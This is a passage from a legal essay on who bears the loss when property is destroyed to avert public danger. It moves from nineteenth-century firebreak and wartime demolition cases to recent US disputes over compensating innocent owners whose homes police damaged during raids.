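Many people would help anyway. Landes and Posner relied heavily on altruism to explain why the common law rarely pays amateur rescuers. David Hyman's *Rescue Without Law* (2006), a study of rescues in the United States, found that rescues were common, including dangerous ones, and that documented refusals to make an easy rescue were extremely rare. He found no sign that state laws requiring people to help had made a difference. This suggests that a $360 bill may deter fewer rescuers than the simple model predicts. But Hyman studied duties to help people in danger, and someone who would pull a stranger from a river might hesitate to break a gate to save a stranger's barn.

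No empirical study appears to have tested whether the duty to pay after private necessity changes how people act. Such a study would be difficult because there are few cases, and courts rarely hear about captains who cast off without causing damage or passers-by who decide not to help. Comparing American and English harbours would not answer the question, because under the 1847 Act on harbour damage an English captain may expect to pay about as much as a captain in Duluth.

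## When may property be destroyed to protect the public, and who bears the loss?

If a cyclist breaks a gate to save one farmer's barn, he must pay the gate's owner under the Restatement. If he breaks it to keep a fire from reaching the town, usually neither he nor the town owes the owner anything. The owner loses a gate in both cases, though many more people benefit in the second. Judges reached the second result mainly in lawsuits over nineteenth-century city fires. Lee (2015) explains in *Emergency Takings* that firefighters then commonly demolished buildings to make firebreaks, gaps too wide for a fire to cross.

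### Surocco v. Geary

On 24 December 1849 a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary was the town's alcalde, its chief magistrate under the Mexican law that still applied there. On the advice of members of the town council, he used gunpowder to blow up a house and store that belonged to Pascal Surocco and others. The owners were carrying out their goods and could have saved more, perhaps all, if he had let them continue. Within minutes the fire reached the site and burned past it.

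The owners sued Geary personally for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500. The California Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). Chief Justice Murray held that a person who destroys a house to stop a fire, in good faith and under apparent necessity, does not have to pay its owner.

Murray traced this right to natural law, which he thought older than any government. He compared it to a shipwrecked man's right to keep a plank that can support only one person. He also called a burning house, or one about to spread the flames, a nuisance that anyone may remove. Otherwise, he wrote, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The comparison with a nuisance suits a house already in flames, but a sound house next to the fire endangers the houses behind it only as much as they endanger the ones behind them. Its owner loses it because of where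 the firebreak has to go.

The owners also relied on California's constitution, which required just compensation for private property taken for public use. Murray answered that Geary had acted for the benefit of individuals or the city, not the State. He took much of his reasoning from the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847), one of thirty-three lawsuits against the man who was mayor of New York during the fire of December 1835. The plaintiffs had lost goods they valued at $200,000 when the mayor ordered a store demolished. Chief Justice Green held that the right to make a firebreak belongs to individuals, and that the building is destroyed to benefit one, a few or many people, but not the State.

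This kept the constitution out of both cases, but it makes the act look like private necessity. Geary's lawyers even called it "an act of private necessity, done for private advantage". That description did not hurt their case in 1853, because courts had not yet firmly established a duty to pay for damage done out of private necessity. Since *Vincent*, a defender of Murray's reasoning has had to argue that a firebreak is a public act, so that the private duty to pay does not apply, but not a public use, so that the constitutional duty does not apply either.

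Murray also refused payment for the goods. He thought that if people had to pay for what the owners might have saved, they would too often wait for the building to be emptied and make the firebreak too late. The Supreme Court of Georgia had been more generous in *Bishop & Parsons v. Mayor of Macon* (1849). As Cohan recounts it, the owners said the mayor had cleared people out of their building about an hour too early. The court denied them the value of the building, which would have burned anyway, but ordered a new trial over the goods. Cohan thinks the Georgia judges were wrong to say that the constitution required payment. Their approach to the goods is still better than Murray's, because it considers whether there was time to save them.

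Dunbar, another victim of the San Francisco fire, had sued the town instead of the alcalde. Referees found that his building would not inevitably have burned. He still lost in the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), because the Mexican decree listing the council's powers did not include the power to destroy buildings to stop a fire. An owner therefore could not recover from the alcalde, who had a natural right to act, or from the town, which had no legal power to make him act.

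### The conditions

Section 196 of the Second Restatement allows a person to enter someone else's land if this is necessary, or he reasonably believes it is, to avert "an imminent public disaster". Section 262 gives a similar privilege over movable property. The drafters' comments, which Cohan summarises, give fires, floods, earthquakes and epidemics as examples, and section 262 also covers protection against a public enemy. The person who acts loses his protection from liability if he acted unreasonably or carelessly did more damage than the emergency required.

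A private citizen may act if no competent official is there, or if one is there but unreasonably refuses to. Once the authorities have taken charge, acting on his own initiative is ordinarily unreasonable.

In February 1862, Union forces had just captured a fort thirty miles from Clarksville, Tennessee, and the town's government had collapsed. Citizens feared what the soldiers would do if they found the merchants' whiskey, so they decided at a public meeting to destroy it and to raise a special tax to repay the merchants. One merchant, who had apparently received nothing, sued some of the citizens. In *Harrison v. Wisdom* (1872), a Tennessee court upheld a jury's verdict for the defendants.

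The trial judge in that case told the jury that the danger had to be real. Chief Justice Green had similarly warned in *American Print Works* that a citizen who acted without statutory authority did so "at the peril of being held responsible for an error of judgment". Under the Restatement, however, a citizen is not liable for a reasonable mistake, so an owner whose house is destroyed to make an unnecessary firebreak may have no claim.

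The drafters commented that the moral obligation to compensate the owner is "obviously very great" and that the law should recognise it. They attributed the lack of a remedy to the rule that people could not sue governments without permission. That rule explains why courts didn't make towns pay, but it isn't a reason why towns shouldn't pay.

The same privilege covers disease, floods and dangerous animals. In *Seavey v. Preble* (1874), a city physician in Maine had stripped the wallpaper from a smallpox patient's room during an outbreak of 107 cases, and the court thought it "infinitely better to do too much" than too little. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to cut down a landowner's red cedars without compensation because they could infect apple orchards up to two miles away. The flood cases include one in which Californians cut a levee on the Sacramento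 River in 1879. A New York court held in 1816 that a man who shot a vicious dog running loose in a village owed nothing. A rabid dog had bitten it a few days earlier, and its owner had ignored requests to confine it. That case is easier than the others because the owner was at fault and the animal was the danger.

### War

In April 1777, fearing that the British would capture Philadelphia, American authorities moved food from the city to a depot at Chestnut Hill. They promised the owners that it was still theirs. The British captured the depot too, along with 227 barrels of flour belonging to a man named Sparhawk, who asked the state for about £919. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected his claim in *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788). Chief Justice McKean reasoned that Congress could lawfully move supplies out of an enemy's reach, and that nothing in the circumstances entitled Sparhawk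 to compensation. The lawfulness of the move doesn't by itself rule out compensation, since the shipowner in *Vincent* acted lawfully and still had to pay. McKean's second ground was that the official who first heard the claim had no power over losses from military operations.

The leading American case is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced, the US Army wrecked an oil depot in Manila that belonged to Caltex, an American company, and drained its tanks into a river. Lee reports that the government paid for the fuel and equipment the army had used and the fuel and vehicles it had destroyed, but not for the depot's other facilities. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government did not have to pay for those facilities. The majority compared the demolition to destroying a few people's property when fire threatens a whole community.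 Justices Douglas and Black agreed that the army could destroy the depot, but thought "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss".

British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma in 1942 to deny them to the enemy, and the company that owned them sued the Crown in Scotland. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the Crown had to pay. The majority made an exception for damage done in the course of fighting, but did not extend it to demolition that commanders ordered to deny resources to an enemy. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the common-law right to compensation when the Crown lawfully destroys property during a war or in contemplation of one. The Act applied to past as well as future destruction, so the company lost the right to compensation it had won. The Act did not change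 the common law for emergencies outside war.

The British judges drew an old distinction. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist whom Cohan quotes, thought a state need not pay for artillery damage, because the claims would soon exhaust its finances and invite endless abuse. But he thought it should pay for damage done "voluntarily and by precaution", such as burning a man's storehouses to keep them from the enemy. The Manila depot belongs in the second group. Somebody ordered its demolition, the owner was easy to identify, and the government had already valued part of the loss.

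In 1872, President Ulysses Grant vetoed a bill Congress had passed to compensate the owner of a house burned by the Union army during the Civil War. Confederate sharpshooters had fired on a Union fort from a house in Paducah, Kentucky, and the Union commander then burned every house within musket range. Grant objected that the bill would invite very large claims, and he called such payments "a matter of bounty rather than of strict legal right". The total cost is a serious reason to limit what each owner gets, but a less persuasive reason to refuse compensation altogether.

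### Property destroyed and property used

American courts have been much readier to order payment when an army uses property than when it destroys it. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Union Army had taken three steamboats to carry its freight, and the Supreme Court held that the government had impliedly promised to pay for them. In *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887), the Court said the government owed nothing for bridges the army had burned to slow the Confederates.

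*Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851) does not fit this division well. An officer forced a trader to accompany an expedition into Mexico with his mules, wagons and goods. The jury found no urgent need for this, so the officer was liable. The Supreme Court added that in a real emergency the officer would not be a trespasser, but the government would have to pay. As Cohan quotes it, that remark covered property "destroyed to prevent it from falling into the hands" of an enemy, which is what happened to the Manila depot. The *Caltex* majority distinguished the case on the ground that the army had used the trader's property.

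As Lee points out, it makes no real difference to the owner whether the government uses property or destroys it. Suppose an army takes 1,000 barrels of fuel from a depot. It must pay if it burns the fuel in its lorries, but under *Caltex* it could pay nothing if it pours the fuel into a river to keep it from enemy tanks. The army destroys the fuel because it gains from doing so, although one might say it receives something only when it uses the fuel. A town that pulls down a house to stop a fire also gains a firebreak. If it wanted the same gap as a precaution when there was no fire, it would have to buy the house.

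A better argument is that fuel the enemy is about to capture is worth very little to its owner. This may well justify a low payment, but it applies equally to fuel that the army uses before then, so it doesn't explain why only one of the two owners is paid.

Sometimes soldiers use a building that someone else destroys. During riots in the Panama Canal Zone in January 1964, American troops drove rioters out of a YMCA building and a Masonic temple and later took shelter in them. The rioters then set the buildings on fire. In *National Board of YMCA v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court denied compensation, mainly because the troops had been defending the buildings for the particular benefit of their owners. Justice Harlan, concurring, would have required payment if the troops had reason to believe that their action put the buildings in greater danger than if they had provided no protection.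 His test is more useful than the distinction between use and destruction because it depends on whether the government made owners worse off for other people's sake.

### The mayor and the town

In *Vincent* the shipping company chose to damage the dock and received the benefit, so it was the only party that could be held liable. In a city fire, the mayor decides to destroy the property, but the town gets most of the benefit. Chief Justice Green had good reason not to hold New York's mayor liable, because the mayor had gained nothing from the demolition that his fellow citizens did not share. But the town is in much the same position as the shipping company, because it has saved its own property at someone else's expense.

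Judges have often defended the rule against payment by arguing that officials would otherwise hesitate to act. In *Sparhawk*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania told a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, taken from a history by the Earl of Clarendon. The Lord Mayor supposedly refused to let anyone pull down forty wooden houses, or remove the furniture of lawyers away from the Temple, one of London's legal quarters, because he feared liability for trespass, and "half that great city was burnt". The Second Restatement's drafters also cited the story, but it may not be true. Lee reports that Derek Muller checked it against Samuel Pepys's diary and found evidence that the mayor was pulling houses down. Muller also thought an earlier start would not have saved the city.

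Even if the story is true, the mayor feared having to pay out of his own pocket. Justice Randolph made a similar point about New York's mayor in *American Print Works*, where he doubted that any officer would act if a jury could later make him pay for a misjudgment. The jurors would rely on bystanders who had "grown much wiser after" the event. This is a strong argument for protecting officials and citizens who act in an emergency, but a town can protect them and still pay the owner itself.

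An official might also hesitate to spend the town's money if it has to compensate owners. Suppose demolishing a $200,000 house that is not yet in much danger would save, on average, $2 million of other people's property. The demolition is worthwhile, but a mayor who thinks only about the treasury would see a $200,000 bill and no income to offset it. Without a duty to pay, however, the same mayor would have no financial reason to spare the house even if demolition would save an average of only $100,000. The best solution is probably to collect the money from the people whose property the firebreak protects. In *Surocco*, Geary's lawyers argued that if anyone had to pay, it should be those people, as in general average.

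### The house that would have burned anyway

Murray noted that Surocco's house would have burned if Geary had left it standing. Suppose a $200,000 house has a 95 per cent chance of burning. If the mayor leaves it alone, the owner has a 5 per cent chance of keeping $200,000, so demolishing it costs him $10,000 in expected value. The danger from the fire accounts for the other $190,000.

This is a reason to pay much less than the full price of the house, but it still leaves a loss of $10,000. If the chance of burning were 50 per cent, the loss from the demolition would be $100,000. The contents can matter even more. If the house holds $50,000 of goods and the owner would on average have carried out four-fifths of them, blowing it up early costs him another $40,000.

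Courts have not followed this reasoning consistently. Surocco got nothing for goods he could have saved, and Dunbar got nothing for a building that might have survived. The reasoning also can't explain why private and public rescuers owe different amounts. If a neighbour pulls down the same $200,000 house to save only his own, he too destroys something with an expected value of $10,000. Pufendorf's rule of partial payment for doomed property already covered private people like him.

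The chance that the house would have burned anyway is also difficult to estimate. In San Francisco the fire burned past the site within minutes, so nobody could seriously claim that the house would have survived. But if a firebreak works, the fire never reaches the site, and the owner can't prove what would have happened. A court would have to rely largely on the official who ordered the demolition, and he has a strong incentive to say that the house was certain to burn.

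The argument also leaves out the houses behind the firebreak, which may have been almost as likely to burn as the one the mayor pulled down. Their owners still have houses at full value, while the owner of the demolished house has rubble. Although he is $10,000 worse off than he could have expected to be an hour earlier, he is worse off than his neighbours by the full value of a house.

### A rule that benefits everyone

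Another argument for not compensating owners is that everyone gains from living in a town that can make firebreaks. Before a fire starts, nobody knows whose house will be in the way, so everyone has reason to accept the risk in return for the protection.

Suppose a fire will destroy 25 houses, each worth $200,000, unless the mayor pulls one down, and each house is equally likely to be chosen. All 25 owners would want him to do it. If the town does not pay, each owner faces a one in 25 chance of losing $200,000, an average loss of $8,000. If the owners share the loss, each loses $8,000, and the owner of the demolished house receives $192,000 from the others. The average loss is the same, but most people would rather lose $8,000 for certain than run a small risk of losing their home. The owners would therefore most likely agree to compensation as well.

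People often face unequal chances of bearing these losses. In 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers breached a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, and flooded thousands of acres of farmland to protect the town of Cairo, Illinois. Engineers had breached the same levee in 1937. The farmers can't expect Cairo to be flooded to protect them in return. The government had bought rights to flood much of their land long before 2011, as one would expect if the burden keeps falling on the same people.

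In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution's compensation clause exists to stop governments from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". Lee distinguishes the need to destroy property from the need to avoid paying for it. A firebreak works just as well if the owner is compensated later. To justify not paying, a government must show a separate difficulty, such as lost records or a disaster so expensive that it can't afford all the claims. Lee thinks a government that is short of money should pay each owner part of the loss.

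That seems right for a country after a major war, and it answers Grant's concern about large claims without leaving every owner to bear the whole loss. A solvent town that has demolished one house has no such excuse, but it can fairly argue that it owes less because the house might have burned anyway.

### Statutes that pay

Some legislatures decided long ago that owners should be paid. A New York law of 1813 let the mayor and two aldermen order a building demolished to stop a fire, and made the city compensate anyone with an interest in the building. During the fire of 1835, water froze in the hydrants, and the mayor ordered the demolition of several warehouses that were still full. Merchants who had only stored goods there sued, but the city owed them nothing because they had no interest in the buildings. The New York Code's *Destruction Of Buildings To Prevent Spread Of Fire* (2006) requires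 New York City to pay everyone with an interest in the building or its contents, in amounts that a jury assesses.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Indemnification for demolition*, part of the state's current law, the owner of a building demolished to stop a fire can recover reasonable compensation from the town only if the demolition stops the fire or the fire stops before it reaches the building. The owner of the building where the fire started gets nothing. The Maine Legislature's *Municipal liability; demolished buildings* also excludes that owner, but as worded it allows other owners to recover whether or not the demolition worked.

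The table shows how these rules apply to the $200,000 house with a 95 per cent chance of burning, on the assumption that "reasonable compensation" means the value of the house before the fire threatened it.

| Rule | Demolition stops the fire | Fire goes out before reaching the site | Fire burns past the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Massachusetts | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
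| Maine | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss from demolition | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The Massachusetts rule resembles general average because the owner receives compensation if the rescue succeeds and bears his own loss if everything burns. Surocco would not have recovered the price of his house under this rule, because the fire burned past it.

Owners could go uncompensated even when a statute seemed to cover them. In November 1872, during a great fire in Boston, the city's postmaster, General Burt, blew up a building in which a tenant named Hall had goods and fixtures worth $60,000 and a lease worth $10,000. Hall later went bankrupt, and the man in charge of his estate sued the city, claiming that the explosion had stopped the fire. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879).

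Massachusetts law required at least three fire engineers, including the chief if he was present, to agree to demolish that building. The chief had instead handed out notes letting individuals blow up buildings as they saw fit, and Burt testified that he had used his own discretion. One of his aims was to keep the fire out of the new post office. Justice Swayne wrote that at common law everyone had the right to destroy property to stop a fire and the owner had no remedy. The statute gave compensation "as a bounty", so an owner had to meet its terms strictly. Hall's estate got nothing because officials had not followed a procedure that he had no way to enforce during the fire.

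The officials' mistake did not necessarily make Burt liable either. In 1844 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had said that individuals who destroy a building without necessity are liable, but that a town is liable only under the statute. So if the explosion was necessary, Hall had no claim against anyone. A fairer statute would make the town pay for any reasonable demolition, whoever ordered it, and leave the town and its officers to settle any procedural mistakes between themselves.

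Other states still treat destruction differently from use. Lee cites laws in Arkansas, Florida and Texas that authorise compensation for property the government commandeers in an emergency, but exclude timber and other property it destroys to make a firebreak. Lee also cites *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), in which the Forest Service burned $6.6 million of a company's timber to fight a forest fire. A federal appeals court let the company's constitutional claim go ahead, because calling the burning fire control does not prove that an emergency made it necessary. Owners with no statute to rely on must make the same kind of constitutional argument. Courts now disagree about it most sharply when police destroy an innocent person's property.

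## Must governments pay for innocent owners' property that police destroy?

The Takings Clause, part of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, entitles owners to just compensation for property "taken for public use". It originally bound only the federal government, but courts now apply it to states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment. It most often matters when a city uses eminent domain to force a family to sell its house for a road. Owners whose homes police have wrecked while pursuing a stranger argue that the clause covers them too.

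Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, described one such raid. On 25 July 2020, a fugitive named Wesley Little brought a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped to Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, which he knew from working there as a handyman. Baker had retired to Montana, and her daughter was preparing the house for sale. The daughter recognised Little, pretended she had to go to the supermarket, and phoned her mother, who called the police. Little let the girl go but stayed in the attic with a gun and told the police he planned to shoot it out.

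The police launched dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors, and flattened the back fence with an armoured vehicle. By the time they got in, Little had killed himself. The explosions left Baker's dog blind and deaf, and the damage came to about $50,000. Her insurer refused to cover damage caused by the police, and the city denied her claim.

### Why a lawful raid can raise a claim

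Everyone in Baker's case agreed that the police had acted properly. That would defeat a claim under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but not one under the Takings Clause. A city also acts properly when it takes land for a school, and it still has to pay the owner. Sotomayor pointed out that McKinney would undoubtedly have owed Baker compensation if it had razed her house to build a park. It destroyed the house for a different public benefit, the safety of its residents and police officers.

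A city can reply that the police did not "take" anything. Baker still owned her house, and nobody used it as the public uses a park. Smith, Clark and Agostino (2026), in *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, make this argument for the city of South Bend, Indiana, and the surrounding county. They quote the jurist St George Tucker, who wrote in 1803 that the Takings Clause was "probably intended" to stop the army from seizing supplies, as it had often done during the Revolutionary War. Seizing a wagon fits the words "taken for public use" better than breaking a window does. But the clause has never covered only army supplies, and when police make a house uninhabitable, its owner loses much of what she would lose in a forced sale.

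Unintended damage is harder to call a taking. In *Yawn v. Dorchester County* (2021), a beekeeping business in South Carolina lost its bees when the county sprayed for mosquitoes. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because the county had not meant to destroy the bees. By the same reasoning, an owner has at most a negligence claim if a police car skids into their fence, but may have a takings claim if an officer deliberately drives an armoured vehicle through it.

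### What state courts have decided

Many state constitutions require compensation for property the government damages as well as property it takes, so owners have often sued under state law.

In *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), the plaintiffs alleged that police had deliberately set a house on fire to force out escaped prisoners hiding there. The Texas Constitution requires compensation for property that the government takes, damages or destroys for public use. The Texas Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could therefore seek compensation without proving negligence, and sent the case back for trial. Houston could still avoid paying if it proved a great public necessity, but mere convenience would not be enough.

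The Minnesota Supreme Court went further in *Wegner v. Milwaukee Mutual Insurance Co.* (1991). A suspect running from the police had hidden in Harriet Wegner's house in Minneapolis, and officers fired tear gas and stun grenades into it. She put the damage at about $71,000, of which her insurer paid about $27,000. The court held that when police damage an innocent third party's property while catching a suspect, the city should compensate that person, and it refused to let Minneapolis rely on public necessity. It also held that the officers should not be liable, because the citizens who benefit from an arrest should share its cost. The same court had decided *Vincent* 81 years earlier, and in both cases it made whoever benefited from the damage pay for it.

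California's constitution also covers damage, but a shop owner lost in *Customer Company v. City of Sacramento* (1995), where police had fired tear gas into the shop to catch a suspect. The California Supreme Court read the damage clause as referring to public works such as roads and drains. It noted that "nearly every other court" had refused constitutional compensation for damage that police cause in the course of their duties. Smith and colleagues report that courts in Oklahoma and Iowa later followed the decision in cases about search warrants. Texas and Minnesota are therefore in the minority.

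The Californian reading leads to an odd result. If a city cracks a wall of one house while digging a sewer and its police blow out a wall of the house next door, only the first owner has a constitutional claim. Yet the second owner may have lost more, and the police damaged her wall on purpose.

More recently, *SWAT takings*, a page on the property law blog inversecondemnation, reports that the Georgia Supreme Court ruled on 9 September 2026 that an apparently valid use of the police power does not automatically defeat an owner's claim. The state had argued that it owed nothing because it had damaged the property under that power. In American law, the police power is a government's general authority to protect health, safety and order, which covers zoning and quarantine as well as policing.

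### The police-power exception

A win under the Takings Clause would have helped owners in every state, but federal appeals courts have rejected their claims on three grounds. The broadest is that a government takes property only when it uses eminent domain, so damage done under the police power is never a taking.

The Tenth Circuit applied this rule in *Lech v. Jackson* (2019). In 2015, an armed man suspected of shoplifting broke into a house belonging to Leo Lech's family in Greenwood Village, Colorado, and shot at the police. During a 19-hour standoff, officers used tear gas, explosives and an armoured vehicle, and the family had to demolish what was left. The city offered $5,000, but Lech said rebuilding and replacing the contents cost nearly $400,000. The court held that the city owed the family nothing under the Takings Clause, even though the police had physically invaded and destroyed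 the house. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind the court in later cases.

In *Hadley v. South Bend* (2025), the police were also at the wrong house. In June 2022, an officer looking for John Parnell Thomas, who was wanted for burglary and murder, mistakenly traced a Facebook account to Amy Hadley's home. The police got a search warrant and used a bullhorn to order everyone out. After Hadley's son, the only person there, came out, officers fired as many as thirty tear gas canisters into the empty house. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, they also smashed windows, ransacked furniture and punched holes in the walls. Thomas had never been there. Hadley put the damage at $16,000 or more, and her insurance covered only part of it.

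The Seventh Circuit rejected her claim, relying on *Johnson v. Manitowoc County* (2011). There, police investigating a murder had broken up the floor of a garage owned by the suspect's landlord. The garage posed no immediate danger to anyone, so the police-power exception extends beyond emergencies. The Federal Circuit has applied the exception to medicines that prosecutors seized from an innocent company as evidence, never used in court, and kept until they were worthless.

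Defenders of this exception rely mainly on *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), in which the state confiscated a car that one of its two owners had used in a crime. The US Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate the other owner, because it had lawfully acquired the car through a power other than eminent domain. *Bennis* is a weaker precedent for a raid on a stranger's house, because the car had been used in the crime, while Hadley's house had no connection with Thomas.

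Smith and colleagues accept that a use of the police power can go so far that it becomes a taking. They explain that "police power" in these cases means only actions that "do not stray into the realm of eminent domain". This makes the exception less extreme but also makes the argument circular. If the police power includes only acts that are not takings, a court can't decide whether a raid is a taking by calling it an exercise of the police power.

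### The necessity exception

A federal trial judge held that the city had taken Baker's property, and in 2022 a jury awarded her nearly $60,000. The city appealed and asked the Fifth Circuit to adopt the police-power exception. The court declined in a 2023 opinion quoted by Texas Lawbook, but it reversed the judgment on a narrower ground. It held that the Takings Clause does not require compensation when it was "objectively necessary" for officers to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

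Baker lost the appeal because she had never disputed that the damage was necessary. She might have argued that some of it was avoidable. According to Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026), her daughter had given the police a key, a garage door opener and the code to the back gate. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, an owner who accepts that the police needed to cause the damage may therefore do worse than one who disputes it.

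Carlos Pena lost on similar grounds. In August 2022, a fugitive running from US marshals pushed him out of his print shop in North Hollywood and barricaded himself inside. A Los Angeles SWAT team fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the shop, ruining Pena's machines and stock at a cost of about $60,000, and then found that the fugitive had escaped. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a general police-power exception exists. It held only that officers do not take property when they destroy it while acting reasonably "in the necessary defense of public safety".

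A necessity exception is easier to defend than the police-power exception because it resembles the common-law rule about firebreaks. But Lee's point about firebreaks applies here too, because needing to destroy property is different from needing to avoid paying for it. The Fifth Circuit relied on history and precedent to treat police emergencies differently, but the precedents are mainly about fire and war, where the property, unlike Baker's house, was often about to be lost anyway.

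### The common-law privilege

In *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024), Tennessee police fired tear gas into Mollie and Michael Slaybaugh's house to arrest their adult son, who was wanted on a murder charge. The police did about $70,000 of damage, though nobody accused the parents of a crime.

The Sixth Circuit rejected the Slaybaughs' claim without adopting either exception. It reasoned that the common law has long given officers a privilege to enter property and use reasonable force to carry out a lawful search or arrest. On this view, the Slaybaughs had always owned their house subject to that privilege. They never had a right to keep officers from breaking in to make a lawful arrest, so the officers did not take that right from them.

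This privilege does not require an emergency, so it could cover damage from a routine search for stolen goods. Unlike the police-power exception, it applies only if the officers' entry and force are both reasonable. The table shows whether an innocent owner could claim under the Takings Clause in three situations if courts applied each rule as worded.

| Rule | Necessary force against an armed fugitive | Reasonable damage in a search for papers, with nobody in danger | Unreasonable force |
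|---|---|---|---|
| Police-power exception (Seventh Circuit) | No | No | Probably not |
| Necessity exception (Fifth and Ninth Circuits) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Common-law privilege (Sixth Circuit) | No | No | Possibly |

In the last column, the owner could also sue under the Fourth Amendment, whichever rule applied.

The Sixth Circuit's argument explains why the officers were not trespassers, but it defeats the Slaybaughs' claim only if the officers' privilege is complete, unlike that of a skipper who may tie up at another's dock in a storm but must pay for the damage. The privilege is certainly complete for the individual officer, who would otherwise risk his savings each time he carried out a warrant. The old cases on officers' personal liability do not settle whether it should also protect the county that sent him.

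Smith and colleagues cite further historical support for non-payment. Under an English statute of 1275, the king could have a castle beaten down "without Recovery" if someone had driven another person's cattle into it and refused the sheriff's demand to release them. They also cite the *Conductor Generalis*, an eighteenth-century guidebook for American law officers. It advised that a constable with a warrant to search for stolen goods was excused for breaking down a door even if the goods were not there.

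Neither text closely matches Baker's or Hadley's case. The person in the castle had refused to hand over the cattle, whereas Baker's daughter handed over the keys. The guidebook's advice concerned the constable's own liability, when people generally could not sue a government without its consent. It also said that the person whose false information had led to the search could be punished. In Hadley's case, a police officer supplied the false information.

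Still, the governments' lawyers are right that owners have not won a raid case under the Takings Clause in any federal appeals court. They call the disagreement between the circuits "illusory" because every court that has considered reasonable damage from a search or arrest has refused compensation. But the circuits' rules could lead to different results in future cases. Hadley might have had a better chance in Texas. If "objectively necessary" means that the danger was real, the damage to her house was not necessary, because Thomas wasn't there. If it means that a reasonable officer would have thought the damage necessary, she would probably still lose, since she conceded that the officers acted reasonably. The Fifth Circuit did not have to choose between these meanings, because Little really was in Baker's attic.

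### The Supreme Court's refusals in 2024 and 2026

Baker, Hadley and Pena each asked the US Supreme Court to hear their cases. The Court chooses most of its cases, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to take one. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not mean the justices agree with it.

The Court denied Baker's petition on 25 November 2024. In a statement joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, Sotomayor did not object to the denial but called the question serious and unsettled. She thought the Court's decisions on fire and war suggested that a government need not pay when the destruction of property is inevitable. The destruction of Baker's property, however, was "necessary, but not inevitable". She would most likely still have had her doors if the police had left them alone, whereas the Japanese would have captured the oil depot in Manila if the army had not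 destroyed it.

On 19 October 2026 the Court refused to hear Hadley's and Pena's cases too. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) records both refusals without comment, among dozens of others. The same day, Sotomayor issued a second statement, again joined by Gorsuch, but in a case about parking tickets, *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago*.

Chicago can confiscate the car of a driver who leaves as few as two parking tickets unpaid. It may then sell the car without reducing the driver's debt or returning any surplus. Ryan O'Donnell owed about $524, and the city sold his car for its scrap value of $273. The Seventh Circuit upheld this as an exercise of the city's police power, relying on the same line of cases under which Hadley had lost. Justice Sotomayor had "serious concerns" about that conclusion. She agreed with the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case because she wanted more lower courts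 to consider the issue first and thought this was not the best case for settling it.

The second statement is more critical of the lower courts than the first. In 2024, Sotomayor mostly described their different approaches. In her 2026 statement, as quoted in Reason's *Gorsuch and Sotomayor unite in another civil liberties case* (2026), she complained that few of the courts' decisions "explain the source" of a police-power exception, and wrote that it was "still an 'open question'" whether any of the approaches fits the Court's precedents. She also asked judges to make sure that deference to the police power "does not eclipse constitutional rights".

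But her sharpest criticism helps O'Donnell more than Hadley or Pena. She doubted that a city could avoid paying by invoking law enforcement when it had directly appropriated property for its own use or to satisfy a debt. Chicago took O'Donnell's car and sold it, whereas South Bend gained no property to sell when Hadley's windows were broken. A future court could therefore reject the Seventh Circuit's blanket exception and still decide that damage from a necessary raid is not a taking. Only two justices have joined these statements, and neither has said how they would decide a raid case.

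The refusals also don't affect state law, under which Baker was eventually paid. After losing in the Supreme Court, she asked the trial court for the same damages under the Texas Constitution. The Fifth Circuit had not decided that claim in 2023 because she had chosen the federal remedy. The city argued that the trial court no longer had power over the case. The judge, who had relied on *Steele* when he first ruled for her, disagreed and awarded her about $60,000 plus interest in June 2025. The city appealed, and on 22 May, almost six years after the raid, the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld her change of remedy in an unpublished opinion, as inversecondemnation's *Uno Reverse! CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026) reports.

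Other owners can't count on the same result. Under *Steele*, Texas cities can raise a defence of great public necessity, and owners in California have no equivalent claim under the state constitution. Hadley also sued under the Indiana Constitution, and in 2024 the federal trial judge sent that claim back to a state court.

### How often cities refuse to pay

The fullest evidence on what happens outside court comes from a study by the Institute for Justice, a law firm and campaign group that represented Baker, Hadley and Pena. The institute published the study, which has a web page titled *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), in September 2026, while Hadley's and Pena's petitions were before the Supreme Court. On the same site, the institute explains that it does research partly "to enhance our effectiveness in court".

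In *A National Study of Compensation for Property Damage Caused by Law Enforcement*, Warren, Tiezzi and Menjou (2026) sampled 222 of the 1,027 local jurisdictions that have the largest police agencies with SWAT teams and identified more than 2,700 claims for 2015 to 2023. They estimate that the 1,027 jurisdictions together received about 12,000 claims over that period. The study leaves out state and federal agencies, many of which did not respond to requests for records.

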